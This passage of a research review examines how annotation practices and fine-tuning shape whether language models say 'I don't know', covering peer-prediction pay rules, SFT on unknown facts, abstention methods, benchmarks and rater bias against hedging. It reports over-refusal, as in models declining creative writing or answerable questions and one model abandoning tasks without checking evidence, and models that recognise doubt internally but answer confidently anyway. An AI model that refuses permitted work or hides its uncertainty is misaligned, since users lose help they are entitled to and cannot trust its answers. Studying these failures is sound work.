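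Carelessness seems to explain only part of this, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, so golden questions might miss them. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. Most of this evidence comes from questions of value, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Questions about obscure facts are somewhere in between, because they have a right answer that the annotator may be unable to recognize.

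Outsiders often can't repeat this kind of analysis on other data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that public datasets don't reliably include rater IDs, and without them nobody can compare a person's earlier and later judgements.

### Paying more for surprising agreement

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to make honesty the best-paid strategy when nobody can verify the answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that paying for simple agreement instead encourages people to over-report the majority answer, unless each person expects their peers to share their view, whatever it is.

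Suppose annotators compare a confident name with "I don't know" across a batch of questions, and 30% of honest judgements favour "I don't know". An annotator who prefers "I don't know" on one question might take that as a sign that others will too, and estimate a 45% chance that a randomly chosen peer will agree. If payment depends only on agreement with that peer, the annotator would expect to be paid 45% of the time for reporting this preference honestly and 55% of the time for choosing the name instead.

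A rule called the peer truth serum pays more for agreement on a rarer answer. The payment is 1 divided by the answer's overall share, so agreement on "I don't know" pays $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$ and agreement on the confident name pays $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. An annotator who honestly reports "I don't know" now earns $0.45 \times 3.33 = 1.50$ on average, while one who switches to the confident name earns $0.55 \times 1.43 = 0.79$.

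Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a different correction in 2013, and *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) combines it with a guaranteed base payment. The correction rewards an annotator for agreeing with a peer on the same task and penalizes agreement across unrelated tasks, where any match is a coincidence. In the example, honest annotators would agree 67% of the time on the same comparison and 58% of the time across two different ones, so their average score would be the difference, 0.09. Someone who always chose the confident name would match a peer 70% of the time in both cases and score zero on average.

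Both rules assume that the tasks are interchangeable, which isn't true of comparisons that share a response. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this overlap. Suppose Ana prefers "I don't know" to an unhedged name. A third response, such as "I think it was Edith Garner", should then have a better chance of beating the unhedged name than of beating "I don't know". One peer compares the third response with the unhedged name, and another compares it with "I don't know". Ana gains if the third response wins the first comparison and loses if it wins the second. If she had preferred the unhedged name, the gain and loss would be reversed. In tests on sushi rankings and music-listening data, the rule gave a stronger incentive for honest reports than for false ones, even though the data didn't fit the theory perfectly. Chen and colleagues did not test the rule on chatbot responses.

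All these rules work poorly for an annotator who knows their taste is unusual. If the annotator in the example thought only 20% of peers would prefer "I don't know" on this question, an honest answer would earn 0.67 under the peer truth serum and switching would earn 1.14. Chen and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that nobody can tell in advance which response others will favour. This assumption is reasonable when comparing two similar paragraphs, but "I don't know" is easy to recognise, and annotators may well have learned how reviewers react to it.

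How a vendor converts scores into money can also break the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show that rules that reward honesty on average may stop doing so when payment depends on reaching a threshold, as it does with many bonuses. Under the peer truth serum, annotators get the top score only by agreeing on "I don't know". In the example, an honest annotator does so on 13.5% of comparisons, and one who always chooses "I don't know" does so on 30%. A bonus reserved for top scores would then pay annotators to choose "I don't know" regardless of what they think.

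A more basic limit is that these payments can reward annotators for reporting what they think, but not for being right. If most people honestly prefer confident guesses, even the best possible peer prediction rule will just collect that preference accurately. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people assess one another, adds that paying for truthful reports makes little sense when the reports are entirely subjective.

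### When the annotator doesn't know

An annotator comparing two responses may have no way to answer "I don't know". The standard reward-model formula has only two outcomes, so an annotator without a tie option has to pick one of the responses.

Forced choices do little harm if undecided annotators choose at random, because the errors cancel and the reward model learns to score the two responses about equally. They do more harm if annotators tend to break ties the same way. If 70% of undecided annotators choose the more confident response, the reward model learns to score it $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points higher, although none of those annotators had a real preference. A tie button would help only if developers kept the ties. Liu, Cai and colleagues, for example, excluded them when testing reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

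Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite work showing that the distribution of answers changes greatly when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Some preferences in comparison data may therefore exist only because the interface required annotators to state one.

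In December 2024, some of Google's raters reportedly lost most of their freedom to skip prompts. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. The old guideline told GlobalLogic's raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. The new one read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

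Google did not dispute the wording in its reply to Engadget. It said that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their combined ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood. If Google's account of how it uses the ratings is right, they don't train Gemini directly, although such measurements can still influence which version of a model a company releases.

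The note is reasonable in principle because it records the rater's uncertainty, which a skip doesn't. It could be useful if someone reads it or gives the rating less weight, but neither Google's reply nor the reported guideline says whether that happens. If nobody uses the note, a rater who can judge only tone and layout contributes the same kind of rating as one who checked the facts, and a wrong answer with good formatting could be rated highly. Casilli's reprint of the Guardian report suggests that the problem continued into 2025. A highly qualified rater said he received several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle, including one on astrophysics that he was supposed to check for accuracy.

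### Is anyone paid to reward uncertainty?

There is no public evidence that any laboratory or vendor pays annotators more for correctly preferring a response that admits uncertainty. The bonus on Prolific was for choosing safer responses, and the peer prediction papers describe rules that a laboratory could adopt. Workers' accounts mostly describe pressure to finish quickly and to match other people's ratings. Most contracts and guidelines are private, so such a bonus may exist. A vendor that grades annotators against a good guideline could also reward this preference indirectly.

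A bonus would probably work best alongside a precise rule. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) describes an experiment in which 307 people labeled images for £4.50, some with the chance of a further £3 for accuracy. The group with both clear rules and the chance of a bonus was the most accurate, at 86.7%. *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2025), a later commentary, contrasts rules with standards, which leave more to the annotator's judgement. "Reward epistemic humility" is a standard. A rule might tell annotators to rank an answer that admits doubt above a confident one if they can't confirm the confident one after searching for ten minutes. A reviewer could check whether annotators had followed that rule, and a vendor could pay them for the ten minutes.

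## Can a written example teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Whether a model should say "I don't know" about the Marlow Fen post office depends on what the model retained from pretraining. The annotator can't see that, and a rule about searching for ten minutes depends only on what the annotator can find. If the model didn't retain the answer, a demonstration that follows the guideline and gets every fact right can still teach it to guess.

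### The argument that demonstrations teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder reported. It has four steps:

1. An annotator answers a question from memory or after a search.
2. The answer may contain a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining.
3. SFT makes the annotator's answer more likely whether or not the model knew the fact.
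4. If the model didn't know it, the training mostly teaches it to produce an answer of the right kind, and it then does the same with other questions it can't answer.

Schulman gave two questions about films as examples. If a model already knows the genre of Star Wars, the demonstration "Sci-Fi" teaches it to say what it knows. But if the model has never read about the spin-off film "Solo", a demonstration that correctly names the film teaches it to make up titles. Schulman expected the same problem when a stronger model writes the demonstrations for a weaker one.

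Leo Gao had published a more general version in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator's response $x$ depends on a fact $h$ that the model doesn't have. The best the model can do is to average over the values that $h$ might take:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

A model that samples from this distribution in effect guesses $h$ and then writes as confidently as someone who knew it. For Marlow Fen, it guesses a name and gives it in the annotator's tone. Gao's main worry was that the model fails silently.

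The opposite error occurs when the annotator knows less than the model. Suppose a small model names Edith Garner in 3% of its attempts and a much larger model names her in 90%. One annotator finds the local-history page, but another runs out of time and honestly writes "I don't know".

| Demonstration | Small model, right 3% of the time | Large model, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Edith Garner" | Practises stating a name it can't recall | Practises stating what it knows |
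| "I don't know" | Practises abstaining when it should | Practises withholding what it knows |

Both annotators worked honestly, but each wrote an example that was good for one model and bad for the other. Gao considered the withholding error less dangerous, although it can hide how much a model knows.

Training also has a larger effect on the model when the example's answer is one the model rarely gives. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a one-token answer, a training step raises that answer's score in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.97 for a name the model gives 3% of the time and 0.10 for one it gives 90% of the time.

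### How often people write facts that the model lacks

The argument matters only if demonstrations contain a fair number of such facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured this for 3,468 demonstrations from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. They split each response into claims and had a language model write five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one.

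By this fairly lenient rule, 79.4% of the claims were within the model's knowledge, so about one in five were not. Long responses are especially likely to include a claim outside it. If such claims were spread evenly, a response with ten claims would contain at least one about 90% of the time. A larger model's knowledge would presumably cover more of what the volunteers wrote, but the annotators would still have no way to tell which parts it covered.

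### What training on new facts does to old ones

The best-known experiment on this argument comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) and is now two model generations old. The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers for each set. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

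They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best accuracy on separate questions, the model had learned few of them and they did little harm. With longer training, accuracy on new test questions followed a simple line:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

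Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model had learned. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts lowers accuracy by about four points. Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. Accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

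The damage also extended to seven types of fact that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering when it didn't know the answer, as Schulman had suggested.

The main result has held up on newer models, but that explanation has held up less well. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones, but it didn't fall when the unknown facts were left out.

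To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model knew nothing about either kind, so if the harm came from learning to answer without knowledge, both should have done similar harm. A million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4 points. Names that mixed real fragments with code had an effect in between. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones with similar names, so that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" weakens the link between Milan and Italy. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related effect from earlier work, in which newly learned answers become more likely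 even in unrelated contexts.

This kind of damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the outputs of an early snapshot of itself. The penalty cut the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. On 15,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, the same penalty cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

Both experiments, however, counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer, where it can either guess or admit that it doesn't know. The models in the Bergadena test were given no examples of "I don't know", so the test provides little evidence about that choice.

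### What a model copies when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the choice directly. They had Llama 2 7B answer each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 12 times and used the number of wrong answers as a measure of how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies on the same questions with different responses:

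| Responses in the training set | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| The right answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" responses as in the second set, placed regardless of familiarity | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

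Kang and colleagues explain this by arguing that when a model can't usefully associate a question with its response, it can still lower its loss by learning which responses usually go with unfamiliar questions. If 30% of the unfamiliar examples had "I don't know" as the response, a model that couldn't tell those examples apart would minimize its loss by giving that response a 30% probability.

A multiple-choice experiment isolated this effect. Researchers trained a model on familiar questions whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and on unfamiliar questions whose answers were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

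The third row of the table matters most for human annotators. An annotator who writes "I don't know" is reporting their own ignorance. Models often can't answer questions about facts that are obscure to people, so the annotator's admissions would match the model's gaps better than randomly placed ones. But where the annotator's gaps differ from the model's, extra admissions only teach the model to abstain more often, not when to abstain. This is why Schulman thought that demonstrations could teach a model how to express uncertainty but that reinforcement learning would have to teach it when. Kang and colleagues' second model shows that demonstrations can teach both, as long as someone writes "I don't know" for the questions the model can't answer.

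Becker and colleagues ran a similar test on the crowdsourced conversations. They trained three versions of the Qwen model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 abstentions. The versions differed only in which facts were kept in the ordinary responses, either claims that the model knew, claims that it didn't, or an equal mix. The researchers then asked each version for biographies of 500 people.

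| Known facts in the ordinary responses | Biographies the model declined | Share of its claims that Wikipedia supported | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three versions were trained on the same number of abstentions, yet one declined to write 43% of the biographies and the others declined 3% and 1%. When the ordinary responses asserted facts that the model lacked, the abstentions had almost no effect. This is the closest available test of Schulman's argument on human-written text, and it supports the argument well. However, it covers only one small model, and the responses without known facts were also shorter. A half-and-half mix of known and unknown facts also did about as much harm as a set with no known facts.

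### Asking the model before writing the answer

The obvious fix is to find out what the model knows before deciding what it should say. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer every training question and used a program to compare its answers with the correct ones. They then added "I am sure" to the examples it had got right and "I am unsure" to the rest. If the model named the wrong person for Marlow Fen, the new example would be "Edith Garner" followed by "I am unsure". This teaches the model to hedge, since it is still trained to give a name. *R-Tuning* also tests a version that replaces the answer instead of adding to it. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which describes the method as broadly adopted, uses "I don't know" as the whole response.

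A variant of *R-Tuning* doesn't need the correct answers to sort the questions. The model answers each question ten times, and a program measures how much the answers vary:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers give $u = 0$, and ten different ones give $u \approx 2.3$. The half of the questions with the highest scores get "I am unsure". This works for a model that guesses a different villager each time. It fails for one that gives the same wrong name ten times, because the question then counts as certain.

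Meta used a more automated procedure for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states the aim as getting the model to "know what it knows" and describes six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as a reference.
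5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use in training.

Meta's procedure gives the model practice at declining to answer, whereas NVIDIA's wiki questions all went into training with their answers. Meta's judge can also check an obscure fact against the passage, which a hurried annotator often can't do.

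Long responses need a finer method, because a model may know most of an answer but lack one detail. Becker and colleagues had a language model rewrite each demonstration without the unknown claims, or write an abstention instead if too little was left. They also tried the simpler method of replacing the human answer with one the base model wrote, but this didn't reduce false claims, because a base model's own text already contains guesses.

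### Who selects the examples then

With these methods, no annotator decides which questions get "I don't know". The model's record of right and wrong answers settles it, under a rule that laboratory staff choose. The rule matters a lot for facts that the model half remembers. Suppose the small model independently has a 3% chance of naming Edith Garner on each attempt:

| The question gets "I don't know" if the model is | Chance for the Marlow Fen question |
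|---|---|
| Wrong on a single attempt | 97% |
| Wrong on all 10 attempts | 74% |
| Wrong on all 170 attempts | 0.6% |

So a developer who samples more to be thorough could teach the model to state a name that it gets wrong 97% of the time. Requiring the model to be right in most attempts would avoid this, but a very strict rule would exclude half-remembered facts, which can be worth training on. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model trained only on facts it always recalled had 60.1% accuracy on facts it sometimes recalled, compared with 69.9% for a model trained on sometimes-recalled facts.

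The labels also apply to only one model. A laboratory can reuse an annotator's answer, such as "Edith Garner", for years, but it has to test every new base model to know which questions should get "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers for one dataset. Becker and colleagues think their own method is too expensive for large training sets, which would need a cheaper way to estimate what the model knows.

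This process doesn't require paying anyone to prefer an honest "I don't know", so it avoids the problems with bonuses and reviewers. The laboratory still has to want the result, even though the model will answer fewer questions.

### The answers that are lost

Gekhman and colleagues measured the cost in their own setting by replacing the responses to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but only on the 58.7% of test questions that the model still answered. Per 100 questions, the change looks like this:

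| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, which many users would accept. In Becker and colleagues' biographies, the full rewriting method cut unsupported claims from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but it also cut supported ones from 5,061 to 2,561. The resulting model declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing. Writing a poem doesn't require obscure facts, so the model had learned to abstain too broadly, which researchers call over-refusal.

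Some models lose many more correct answers when they are trained to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models abstain when neither their own knowledge nor the documents they retrieve can answer a question. Fine-tuning Trust-Align 3B to abstain raised the share of these questions on which it did so from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the questions that did have an answer. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned model declined. On those it attempted, the fine-tuned model was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the original. The fine-tuning made the model abstain far more often but hardly improved its choice of when to abstain.

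### Does abstention carry over to new topics?

Nobody can test a model on every question it will meet, so the habit of saying "I don't know" has to generalise. Zhang and colleagues called the ability to decline a "meta-skill" because a model trained on five datasets was also better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on a sixth. Their single-dataset experiments gave mixed results. On types of fact absent from training, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 on this ranking measure, compared with 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

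Their most striking results are on questions with no answer, such as those about invented concepts. On one set built around false premises, the larger model declined 95.9% of the questions, compared with 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model should have declined every question in that set, so one that declined everything would have scored 100%. Becker and colleagues used sets in which half the questions were answerable. On questions with made-up nouns, their rewritten data raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 50.7% to 79.1%, but the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 67.7% to 62.6%.

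Later researchers have been less optimistic than Zhang and colleagues. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly between domains. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a partial exception, describes a small model trained with reinforcement learning to abstain and to explain what is missing. The model abstained more often on unanswerable questions about Carnatic music, a subject absent from its training data, while its accuracy on the answerable ones stayed about the same. Schulman may therefore have been right that reinforcement learning helps models decide when to abstain, even if demonstrations can also help.

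### Where models stand

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Many lack necessary information, such as one that asks for a dog's drug dose without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no agreed answer. The Marlow Fen question does have an answer, but the model may not know it. Unanswerable questions should be the easier case, because a model can often recognise them from their wording.

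The models still did badly, and larger ones were hardly better. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. One of them, s1.1, a version of the *s1* model trained on 1,000 hard questions, often invented the missing information. Doubt appeared in such models' reasoning but usually not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. Part of the problem is therefore what training teaches models to say. A system prompt describing when to abstain did raise the abstention rate.

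Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 through its training stages. SFT and preference tuning improved abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during SFT, possibly because few demonstrations covered that case. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made abstention worse. By contrast, Becker and colleagues found that OLMo 3 declined 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after preference tuning and 229 after reinforcement learning. So a later stage can make a model abstain more or less than it did after SFT, depending on what that stage rewards.

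Results from 2026 vary much more between models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. They abstained on 9.2% to 39.0% of the tasks, and more reasoning lowered the rate for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family. By the autumn, some models were abstaining too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by about 5 percentage points on average. A model that doesn't know the science has reason to abstain in both cases, but the small increase suggests that the rates depend more on a model's general tendency to abstain than on the question.

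*EarthRecord* (2026) separates that tendency from good judgement more clearly. Models used tools to examine satellite images and answer questions about changes in land. For 12 of the questions, the evidence was insufficient, so the right response was to abstain.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (of 36 runs) | Abstained on recognition questions, where it counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
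| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 32.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra usually gave up on the recognition questions after about two tool calls, and in 95% of those cases it hadn't looked at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol declined nearly as many of the impossible questions as Astra did and gave up on few of the others, so a model can abstain reliably without losing many answers. In this test, though, a model can look at more evidence before it decides, while a model asked about Marlow Fen without a search tool has only its memory.

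## Do human judges prefer confident answers?

Studies are mixed on whether raters penalize responses that admit uncertainty. People choose hedged responses slightly less often, but that could be due to their instructions, their taste, their beliefs about the model or their inability to check the answer, and each cause would need a different remedy. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on overconfidence in language models, presents as fact the common view that raters penalize doubt, and argues that models learn to answer confidently as a result.

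### What the guidelines put first

InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness first in the training data, although Ouyang and colleagues said they "really care about" truthfulness and harmlessness. Putting those two first would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. That raised design problems the researchers left for later, such as how much risk each application could tolerate and how to keep the model from refusing harmless requests.

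OpenAI published an excerpt from the guideline for the final evaluations, which reversed the earlier order and put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness. Annotators were usually to rank the more truthful response higher, but another response could win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The excerpt has no rule for "I don't know", and its only example of hedging is one to avoid. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the false premise instead of answering "It's not totally clear".

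For the Marlow Fen question, the order matters mainly when the annotator can't check the name. If the annotator knows the name is wrong, it is both untrue and unhelpful, so it should lose to "I don't know" under either rule. An unchecked name looks helpful but may be false, so putting helpfulness first favours it.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from the data vendor, has annotators rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". It defines accuracy as not misleading the user, but also as including all relevant information, which an answer of "I don't know" can't do. Annotators should also write open-ended prompts and avoid overly specific ones, so the Marlow Fen question might never enter the data. It could help that annotators work on topics in their own field and must explain each ranking in writing. A laboratory could find out from the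 explanations whether they had marked a response down for its doubt or for something else, but a standard reward model learns only from the rankings.

Annotators can disagree even when they are given a clear order of priorities. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that they can share the same values and still differ over what "helpful" or "honest" means.

### InstructGPT's over-hedging

OpenAI's instruction to reward epistemic humility may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode. GPT-3 replied that the ball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and its distance from the pumpkin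 before mentioning that the pumpkin might crack or be obliterated.

They suspected that their annotators tended to reward hedging in general and that the reward model had learned to do the same. If so, a written instruction can make annotators favour doubt even when helpfulness officially comes first. Annotators can easily see that a response sounds humble, but they need some knowledge of the subject to tell whether the doubt is justified.

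Another of the researchers' examples shows that a response can hedge and still mislead the user. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then described several theories, including one that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

This is weak evidence about annotators, and the researchers' explanation is an informed guess. They picked the prompts to illustrate faults, didn't measure how often the model over-hedged, and don't describe any comparison with a model whose annotators never got the instruction.

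### Weakeners in chosen and rejected texts

The main evidence that annotators dislike doubt comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They collected 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners from models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They then measured how often these phrases appeared in four datasets of comparisons that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Two of the datasets came from OpenAI, one of answers based on web searches and one of summaries. The other two were Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data and a synthetic set of responses to instructions.

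| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In direct comparisons, weakened texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Plain texts won 9% more often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against weakeners but have no matching preference for strengtheners.

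The difference is statistically significant but small. If the datasets have equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, annotators chose a text with a weakener about 47% of the time and one with a strengthener about 48% of the time. It would be hard to conclude from these figures alone that annotators treated doubt differently from certainty, but the direct comparisons are better evidence of that.

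The result is also harder to interpret because the published rates combine all four datasets, and the synthetic one, judging by its name, probably doesn't record human choices. And a weakener doesn't always express the model's own doubt. In a summary, "possibly" may accurately report what the original writer said.

A more basic difficulty is that hedged answers are often wrong. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their confidence while answering multiple-choice questions. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and those with weakeners 32% of the time. Suppose these rates applied to the comparison data, and annotators cared only about accuracy and chose at random when both answers were right or both were wrong. A weakened answer would then beat a strengthened one about 40% of the time:

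$$0.32 \times 0.47 + \tfrac12\,(1 - 0.32 \times 0.47 - 0.53 \times 0.68) \approx 0.40$$

So people who don't dislike expressions of doubt could produce a larger gap than the one in the datasets. This doesn't prove that the annotators were neutral, because the accuracy rates come from different tasks. But to show a bias against doubt, researchers would need to compare hedged and unhedged texts that were equally accurate, which the dataset analysis didn't do.

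### A small gap and a large penalty

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model directly. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a response, such as "I think it's", without the answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with strengtheners 0.82, and openings with weakeners −1.86.

Under the standard formula for comparisons, a gap of 5.9 points means people would choose the plain response over the weakened one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, plain texts won only slightly more often than weakened ones. The reward model's scores either greatly exaggerate the annotators' preference or mean little because the unfinished responses were so unlike its training data. Plain openings also scored 3.2 points higher than strengthened ones, more than half the size of the first gap, so a dislike of doubt can't explain all of it.

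Researchers sometimes use reward scores as evidence about people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites the scores as a sign that human preference data is biased against uncertainty. The scores are weak evidence for that, although they do affect what RLHF teaches. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar penalty in newer reward models.

The researchers then compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the model trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2's chat models also reversed the pattern of their base models. The annotators didn't favour strengtheners over plain statements, but the prompts pushed the models to express confidence in words. In a choice between a weakener and a strengthener, even a mild preference for the strengthener could cause this reversal, especially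 if the reward model exaggerates it.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

A more recent analysis also found a mild preference against doubt. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined users' votes on 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena. For each pair, a Gemini model decided which response showed more of a given trait, such as confidence, or whether neither stood out. The researchers then calculated how well the trait predicted the vote:

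$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times r$$

Here $r$ is the share of pairs in which one response showed the trait more, and $a$ is the share of those pairs in which users voted for that response. A strength of zero means the trait doesn't help predict votes.

| The response... | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
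| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| acknowledges its limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |

A strength of −0.05 could reflect a weak preference across all conversations or a fairly strong one that matters only when one response admits more uncertainty than the other. If the responses differed in this way in every pair, users voted for the one admitting more uncertainty 47.5% of the time. If they differed in only one pair in five, users voted for it in 37.5% of those pairs.

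Unlike the annotators in the older datasets, these users both favoured confident statements and disfavoured doubt. Findeis and colleagues found a similar preference for confidence in PRISM, which focuses on controversial topics, but they caution that their method shows only correlation. Confident responses may also be longer or more often correct, and Gemini's choice of the more factual response could depend on tone.

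Refusals are a separate problem. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that users of LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, tend to vote against them. A user who resents a refusal to help with a harmless request might still accept an honest "I don't know", but a dataset with few abstentions can't show whether that is so. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express.

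### Relying on an answer and liking it

Zhou and colleagues also studied how people use hedged answers. Twenty-five people in the US saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with the first words of a reply from an AI called Marvin. Without seeing the answer itself, they had to decide whether to rely on it or look it up later.

| Wording | Share who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
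| Strengthener | 89% |
| Plain statement | 86% |
| Weakener | 10% |

People treated plain statements almost exactly like confident ones. A model can therefore sound certain without words that express certainty, which may be why annotators have little reason to reward such words.

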